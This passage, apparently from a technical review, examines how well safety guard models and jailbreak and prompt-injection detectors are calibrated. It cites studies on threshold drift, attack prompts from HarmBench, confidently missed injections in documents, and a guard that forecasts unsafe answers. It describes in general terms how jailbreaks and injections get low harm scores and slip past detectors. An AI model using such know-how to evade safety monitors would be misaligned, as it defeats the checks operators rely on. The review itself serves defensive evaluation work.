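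Changes in harmless traffic alone can change the false-positive rate. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) show this for jailbreak detectors in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested four detectors that use a chatbot's internal signals and one that measures how unusual the text is. For each of four chatbots, they set a 5% false-positive threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then measured the false-positive rate on real user prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat. On each dataset, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 detector-chatbot pairs.

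The table gives results for the simplest internal detector, a logistic regression on the chatbot's hidden states. The detection columns show averages over 12 families of jailbreak attacks.

| Chatbot | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold (%) | False positives on WildChat, Dolly threshold (%) | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold (%) | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
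| Llama-2 | 19.8 | 23.2 | 95.4 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3 | 12.4 | 17.4 | 88.0 | 68.3 |
| Mistral | 16.6 | 25.6 | 76.5 | 50.6 |
| Vicuna | 16.4 | 15.2 | 76.5 | 40.3 |

With only 200 prompts, chance could raise a nominal 5% false-positive rate to about 9%, but most of the measured rates were higher than that. For another detector, MTK, thresholds set on equally small samples from ToxicChat still gave a lower false-positive rate than the Dolly threshold, so the type of prompt mattered more than the number.

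Dolly was an especially poor choice for setting the thresholds of MTK and the logistic regression because their reference or training data included other Dolly prompts. Both gave new Dolly prompts unusually low scores, which put the threshold too low for real users. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly.

Setting the threshold on real traffic fixed most of the false-alarm problem but also lowered detection. MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although their average AUROC was as high as 0.96.

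Small errors in the threshold can have large effects when many attacks have similar scores. One attack family adds a fixed template and a string of optimised characters to each request. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

These are jailbreak detectors rather than guard models that label content, but the threshold problem doesn't depend on how a detector produces its score. Resetting a false-alarm limit requires only safe examples. In traffic where harm is rare, an operator can take a random sample and remove the few harmful inputs. With 500 safe examples and a 5% limit, the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold would have a standard error of about one percentage point. Refitting the probabilities is harder because it also requires harmful examples, or at least a good estimate of how common they are.

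### Training a guard to have portable confidence

If a fitted correction doesn't carry over, a developer could instead train the guard so that its confidence changes less between kinds of input. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *UNIGUARD* with a 0.6-billion-parameter guard. This training changes the guard's weights, so it isn't post-hoc recalibration, but the researchers compare it with post-hoc corrections.

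They started with Qwen3Guard 0.6B and 1,000 examples from public safety datasets. A language model rewrote each example in other formats, such as a longer conversation or a log of an AI agent using tools. During training, they compare the guard's confidence c on one version with r, the average probability it gives to the true label on other versions of the same case. The calibration penalty is

0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

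Suppose the guard is 95% confident about a prompt but assigns the true label a probability of only 60% when the same case appears as an agent log. The gap exceeds the 0.05 tolerance by 0.30, so the penalty is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. An equally large gap in the other direction receives half the penalty, because Pham and colleagues consider overconfidence more dangerous. Each training batch contains two versions of a case, so r comes from only one other version at a time.

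The guard was tested on three benchmarks with formats or rules that were not in its training data. ATBench contains records of agents using tools, PolicyGuardBench covers whether an agent broke a given policy, and DynaBench applies user-written policies to conversations. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Version | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 | 43.4 |
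| New training without the calibration penalty | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 | 30.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 | 18.5 |
| Contextual calibration | 17.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 15.3 |
| Thermometer | 9.1 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| New training with the calibration penalty | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |

The original model's average ECE was 6.5% on eight standard tests of prompts and responses but 43.4% on the new formats, so its calibration on familiar benchmarks was a poor guide to how well it would transfer. The new training hardly changed the result on the standard tests.

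Confidence trained in this way transferred much better than a single fitted temperature. Pham and colleagues chose that temperature using 100 held-out cases from their own generated dataset. The guard probably made fewer confident errors on those cases than on the outside benchmarks, which would make the temperature too low for the benchmarks.

Thermometer came much closer, achieving about 90% of the reduction that the calibration penalty gave. It trains a small extra model to predict a suitable temperature for each task, so it can adjust to new data without changing the guard. Its result suggests that much of temperature scaling's weakness comes from using the same temperature for every task. Pham and colleagues didn't test Platt scaling.

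The comparison has a flaw, however. Temperature scaling should have left the guard's F1 unchanged, but on PolicyGuardBench it was 66.8 for the version without the calibration penalty and 64.7 for the temperature-scaled version. Pham and colleagues may have applied the temperature to a different training run, in which case some of the differences in ECE could come from differences between the runs.

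A better reason to train for calibration is that, in one test, it kept human review close to the planned amount on new data. Pham and colleagues used their own data to choose a confidence threshold at which the guard classified at least 80% of cases and sent the rest to human reviewers. On the three new benchmarks, the guard trained with the penalty still classified 73% to 78% of cases without review. The guard trained without the penalty classified only 34% to 42%, so reviewers would have had to handle about three times as many cases as planned.

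Temperature scaling with a newly chosen threshold could not have prevented this, because it leaves the review queue unchanged. Training with the penalty can change which cases get low confidence and how they are spread across formats.

The steadier workload doesn't show that the guard chose better cases to send to review. On PolicyGuardBench, sending 22% of cases raised F1 on the rest only from 64.8 to 67.2. The version without the penalty reached an F1 of 79.9, but on far fewer cases, and Pham and colleagues don't compare the two at the same workload.

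They also limit their claim to new formats and policies. Their training data is synthetic, and they don't claim that the guard's confidence will stay calibrated on new kinds of harm. Whether training transfers to new kinds of harm better than a fitted correction does is still an open question.

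## Whether corrections hold under jailbreak attacks

A jailbreak attack can give a harmful prompt the same score as a safe one, and a correction that uses only that score cannot separate them. If a classifier gives both a disguised harmful request and an ordinary greeting an unsafe score of 0.001, temperature scaling with T = 2.7 raises both to 0.07, and T = 9 raises both to 0.32. Adding an intercept large enough to flag the request would also flag the greeting.

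A score can be well calibrated on ordinary traffic and still be far too low for an attacker's messages. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary inputs with a score of 0.001 is harmful, and an attacker finds wordings that get harmful messages the same score. The true rate of harm among the attacker's messages is 100%. If 1,000 of them join 99,000 ordinary inputs with that score, the right score for the whole group rises to about 0.011, but a correction fitted before the attack still returns 0.001.

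### Attack prompts

Liu and colleagues tested the three corrections on a 602-item adversarial set from HarmBench. Each item has a jailbreak prompt and a chatbot's response. They kept the settings they had used on the other benchmarks. The first column of figures shows each guard's uncorrected ECE on HarmBench's 239 plain harmful prompts, for comparison.

| Guard model | Plain prompts, ECE (%) | Attack prompts, ECE (%) | With temperature (%) | With contextual (%) | With batch (%) |
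|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 58.7 | 65.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3 | 59.6 | 57.6 | 35.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8 | 46.2 | 44.5 | 36.3 | 50.7 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 50.5 | 40.4 | 40.8 | 54.5 | 52.2 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 59.4 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 52.5 | 56.6 |
| WildGuard | 6.3 | 34.9 | 34.3 | 26.2 | 38.6 |
| Average | 37.2 | 50.8 | 49.1 | 43.9 | 54.2 |

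The averages are recalculated from the rows. The paper's printed averages for the attack prompts are different, and three of the four match the rows only if WildGuard is excluded.

Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard have an ECE 29 to 37 points higher on attack prompts than on plain ones. The original Llama Guard was already so poorly calibrated on plain prompts that the attacks made little difference, and both Aegis guards were somewhat better calibrated on the attacks. The comparison is only rough because the two sets contain different requests.

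Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE by less than two points. It cannot bring a guard's confidence in its prediction below 0.5, so a guard that misses 70% of the attacks would still have an ECE of at least 20%.

Liu and colleagues don't state how they labelled the attack prompts, but they probably labelled all of them harmful, because HarmBench consists of requests for harmful output. The original Llama Guard's ECE of 69.3% supports this. An overconfident guard's ECE can't exceed its error rate, so the guard was probably wrong on more than two thirds of the prompts. Llama Guard strongly tends to predict "safe", which would explain so many errors if every prompt was labelled harmful.

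WildGuard's reported F1 of 92.8% and ECE of 34.9% on the attack prompts are hard to reconcile. The paper presents them as showing a guard that classifies well but has unreliable confidence. But an F1 of 92.8% means an error rate of at most 13.4%, whatever the mix of labels, and overconfidence can't add more than the error rate to ECE. At least 21.5 points of the ECE would have to come from underconfidence, although WildGuard was overconfident on the other data. The other possibility is that the F1 and the ECE were computed from different labels or different verdicts.

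### Contextual calibration makes most guards stricter

Contextual calibration had the lowest average ECE on the attack prompts. But a stricter guard tends to look better calibrated if every prompt is harmful, as it did on the plain harmful prompts.

The results fit this explanation for all six guards. The correction raises the unsafe scores of five guards, and their ECE fell. It lowers the unsafe scores of Aegis-Guard-Defensive, whose ECE rose from 40.4% to 54.5%. That is almost the same as the uncorrected ECE of Aegis-Guard-Permissive, 54.4%, so the correction again had about the same effect as switching to the more lenient version.

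Llama Guard 2 improved most, from 59.6% to 35.0%. With the correction and a cut-off of 0.5, it flags everything with a raw score above 0.011. The same correction nearly tripled its ECE on the mostly harmless OpenAI Moderation prompts, a drawback that can't be detected using an attack set without safe prompts.

Some attacks get past even a very strict threshold. After correction, WildGuard flagged almost every plain harmful prompt but still had an ECE of 26.2% on the attack prompts. If most of its corrected scores are close to 0 or 1, about a quarter of the attacks had raw scores below its effective cut-off of 0.005.

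Batch calibration made five of the six guards worse, as expected if the batch contains only attacks.

### Responses to attacks

Guards had much lower calibration error when they judged the chatbot's response. Liu and colleagues tested nearly the same responses twice, once with the plain harmful request as context and once with the attack prompt. The corrected figures in the table are for the attack prompts.

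| Guard model | Plain request as context, ECE (%) | Attack prompt as context, ECE (%) | With temperature (%) | With contextual (%) | With batch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 23.2 | 30.8 | 30.1 | 21.2 | 19.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 13.7 | 31.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.2 | 20.8 | 8.8 | 33.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 26.1 | 21.5 | 21.8 | 11.8 | 13.8 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 18.0 | 12.1 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
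| HarmBench-Llama | 15.1 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 35.2 | 26.3 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 13.1 | 19.8 | 17.9 | 29.1 | 18.7 |
| MD-Judge | 17.7 | 12.9 | 17.2 | 32.9 | 12.9 |
| WildGuard | 12.8 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.8 | 20.3 | 18.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 |

Replacing the plain request with the attack prompt barely changed the average. A harmful answer usually looks harmful however the user obtained it. But ECE rose by 7 to 12 points for the original Llama Guard and the two HarmBench classifiers. Lek and colleagues separately tested how much the prompt influences verdicts on responses. The verdict changed in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and 6% for LLaDA-Guard.

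Part of the gap between prompts and responses probably comes from the mix of safe and harmful labels. About 45% of the responses are harmful, so a guard that confidently classifies everything as safe is wrong on fewer than half of them, but it is wrong on every prompt in an all-harmful set.

The paper concludes that temperature scaling works best on responses and reports an average of 17.1% for it. But the individual results average 18.1%, which is slightly worse than batch calibration. Temperature scaling's whole gain comes from Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and the average for the other seven guards rises from 19.6% to 20.1%. Batch calibration's gain comes almost entirely from the original Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard-Defensive. An operator using a different guard can't depend on either method.

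### Results by chatbot

Liu and colleagues also split the responses by the chatbot that wrote them, keeping ten chatbots with 33 to 69 responses each. The last four columns are averages over these ten chatbots.

| Guard model | Lowest and highest ECE, uncorrected (%) | Mean ECE, uncorrected (%) | With temperature (%) | With contextual (%) | With batch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.5 to 49.4 | 31.7 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 31.3 |
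| Llama Guard 2 | 5.8 to 39.4 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 34.9 | 26.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17.1 to 36.5 | 27.8 | 25.8 | 39.0 | 26.9 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.2 to 40.8 | 31.4 | 29.5 | 27.3 | 30.7 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 17.4 to 36.3 | 27.6 | 26.5 | 27.8 | 30.9 |
| HarmBench-Llama | 6.4 to 26.7 | 20.1 | 19.9 | 27.5 | 20.1 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 3.0 to 30.1 | 18.6 | 17.7 | 25.6 | 17.7 |
| MD-Judge | 14.4 to 26.2 | 21.2 | 21.9 | 39.3 | 24.7 |
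| WildGuard | 9.2 to 37.3 | 19.8 | 18.2 | 23.0 | 19.7 |

Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine guards, by 0.2 to 2.7 points. MD-Judge again got slightly worse. Contextual calibration helped only the original Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard-Defensive.

Small samples exaggerate the wide range across chatbots, which the paper treats as a sign of unreliable guards. With 60 verdicts, even a perfectly calibrated guard would have an ECE of about 3% by chance if all its scores fell in one bin near 0.93, and about 8% if they were spread evenly over four bins between 0.5 and 1. Temperature scaling spreads extreme scores over more bins, which increases this bias, so the table may understate the benefit of scaling.

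The split results also aren't quite consistent with those for the full set. With the same bins, the ECE of a whole set can't exceed the average ECE of its parts, weighted by size. HarmBench-Llama's weighted average over the ten chatbots is 19.7%, but its ECE on the full set is 27.1%. The 62 responses outside the ten groups would need an ECE of about 92% to explain the difference, so the two analyses probably used slightly different inputs.

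### How a low overall error can hide missed attacks

When attacks are rare, a guard can miss nearly all of them with high confidence and still have a low ECE. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured this in three detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads, such as an email. The detectors are small classifiers with a narrower task than content moderation, but the same problem arises with their scores. For each detector, the table compares the ECE on all inputs with the ECE on attacks alone. The ECE on attacks is the average distance between an attack's score and 1.

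| Detector | Jailbreak prompts, all inputs (%) | Jailbreak prompts, attacks alone (%) | Harmful instructions in documents, all inputs (%) | Harmful instructions in documents, attacks alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 8.7 | 16.9 | 18.8 | 75.9 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 2.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 90.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 15.9 | 36.4 | 6.6 | 98.2 |

The gap is much smaller for jailbreak prompts, which the detectors mostly recognised. About half of the items in that set are attacks, compared with only 60 of 838 (7.2%) in the document set. A detector that scored every document zero would therefore have an ECE of 7.2% while missing every attack. Prompt Guard 2 86M's ECE of 6.2% looks good only because so few of the documents are attacks.

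Biswas states the general rule as a proposition. If m of N inputs are attacks that the detector misses with scores near zero, they add at most

m / N

to the overall ECE, since each input has a weight of 1/N and no gap can exceed 1. Fifty missed attacks among 100,000 inputs can add at most 0.05 percentage points, however confident the detector was. NLL also dilutes rare errors, but less. If each of the 50 attacks scored 0.001, they would add 0.0035 to the average NLL, which is still easy to overlook.

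A low overall ECE is still accurate in such a case. If one in 2,000 low-scoring inputs is an attack, a score of 0.0005 is correct for the group. The ECE on attacks alone mostly measures how well the detector finds attacks, not how well it is calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated detector gives some attacks low scores. It is still useful because an attacker's messages have a different mix of harmful and safe inputs than ordinary traffic.

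The detectors also gave their mistakes high confidence. In every test with at least ten missed attacks, their average confidence that those attacks were safe was 99% or more. This is partly because the thresholds were low. Biswas set each threshold so that about 1% of safe prompts in a separate benchmark exceeded it, which put the thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028. With a threshold of 0.004, every missed attack has a "safe" probability above 99.6%. But the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, so most were not close to the threshold. A rule that sends uncertain verdicts to a reviewer would let such attacks through.

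Choosing a new threshold did not help the three detectors on documents. At a false-positive rate of 1% on the safe documents, they missed between 68% and 100% of the attacks. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, had an AUROC of 0.91 on one group of document attacks but missed 80.5% of them at its old threshold. It flagged only 0.1% of the safe documents, so there was room to lower the threshold.

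### Temperature scaling on a set made mostly of attacks

In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested temperature scaling on 47,611 inputs, 88% of which were prompt-injection attacks. They fitted the temperatures for the two Prompt Guard models on 2,000 separate examples. For a GPT-5.5 judge, which states its own probabilities, they fitted the temperature on 1,000 others.

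| | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M | GPT-5.5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed, before and after (%) | 93.2 | 90.8 | 17.1 |
| ECE before (%) | 82.1 | 80.1 | 22.1 |
| ECE after (%) | 57.1 | 60.7 | 26.9 |
| NLL before | 5.06 | 4.63 | 0.66 |
| NLL after | 1.10 | 1.26 | 0.55 |
| Mean score of missed attacks, before | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.059 |
| Mean score of missed attacks, after | 0.287 | 0.234 | 0.131 |

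Scaling raised the scores of the missed attacks a lot, but Prompt Guard 2 86M still missed the same 39,119 attacks. Its NLL fell by more than three quarters but was still worse than the 0.69 that a constant score of 0.5 would give. The judge's NLL improved while its ECE got worse, probably because scaling also lowered the scores of the 83% of attacks it had caught.

These figures depend heavily on the mix of inputs. Prompt Guard 2 86M had an ECE of 6.2% on the documents that Biswas used and 82.1% here, although most of the attacks in both sets came from the same benchmark, BIPIA. The attacks that the detector missed in this set make up 82.2% of all inputs, almost exactly its ECE.

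Human or model review doesn't compensate for a detector this weak. Lan and colleagues sent the least certain inputs to the GPT-5.5 judge, using a very strict threshold. With Prompt Guard 2 86M as the first filter, the system had to refer 91.9% of all inputs to miss no more than 1% of attacks, and at that point it flagged 40.6% of the safe inputs. Temperature scaling didn't change either figure.

Making a detector stricter can also cause false alarms on safe prompts that resemble attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three prompt-injection detectors and tried every threshold on each. None reached an F1 of 95% while flagging at most 10% of safe, security-related prompts from public sources. Even with the most favourable thresholds, the false-positive rates averaged 23% to 28%. Correcting the scores with an increasing function could not improve on these results, even with a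 new threshold.

### A guard trained to estimate risk

If an attack disguises the prompt, a guard can instead check the answer as the chatbot generates it. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that uses the first few tokens of an answer to estimate the probability that the full answer will be unsafe. The guard is a trained model rather than a post-hoc correction, but its training target is already a probability.

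That target came from letting a chatbot begin an answer and then sampling 16 continuations. A separate judge model labelled each finished answer, and if four of the 16 were unsafe, the target was 0.25. ProbGuard then learned to predict this number from the prompt and the probabilities that the chatbot gave to its 50 most likely tokens at each step. Unlike the chosen tokens alone, these probabilities contain information about other answers the chatbot might have given.

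Ten tokens into an answer, ProbGuard's ECE averaged 3.7% across three chatbots and three prompt sets, compared with 13.1% for the best alternative, a version of Qwen3Guard that monitors answers as they are written. ProbGuard had the lowest ECE in eight of the nine combinations. The comparison favours ProbGuard because its training prompts came from the same three sources as the test prompts, and the same judge model produced the targets for training and testing. Guards such as Llama Guard 3 were trained to classify text rather than predict how an unfinished answer will end.

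Huang and colleagues also ran six jailbreak attacks but reported only how often they succeeded, so ProbGuard's calibration under attack is unknown. The table gives results for one chatbot, Qwen3-8B. The ECE is the average over the three ordinary prompt sets, and the last two columns show the share of attacks that succeeded on requests from two benchmarks.

| Guard | ECE without attacks (%) | AdvBench attacks that succeeded (%) | HarmBench attacks that succeeded (%) |
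|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.8 | 37.8 |
| ProbGuard 8B | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 14.6 | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 19.4 | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 23.2 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.3 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

ProbGuard did best on both measures, but among the other guards a low ECE was not associated with better protection. Llama Guard 3's ECE was more than twice that of the streaming Qwen3Guard, yet it let through less than a quarter as many AdvBench attacks. The success rates depend on the thresholds, which Huang and colleagues chose for the highest F1 on ordinary data. They report no false-positive rates at those thresholds, so some guards may have stopped more attacks only because they blocked more of everything.
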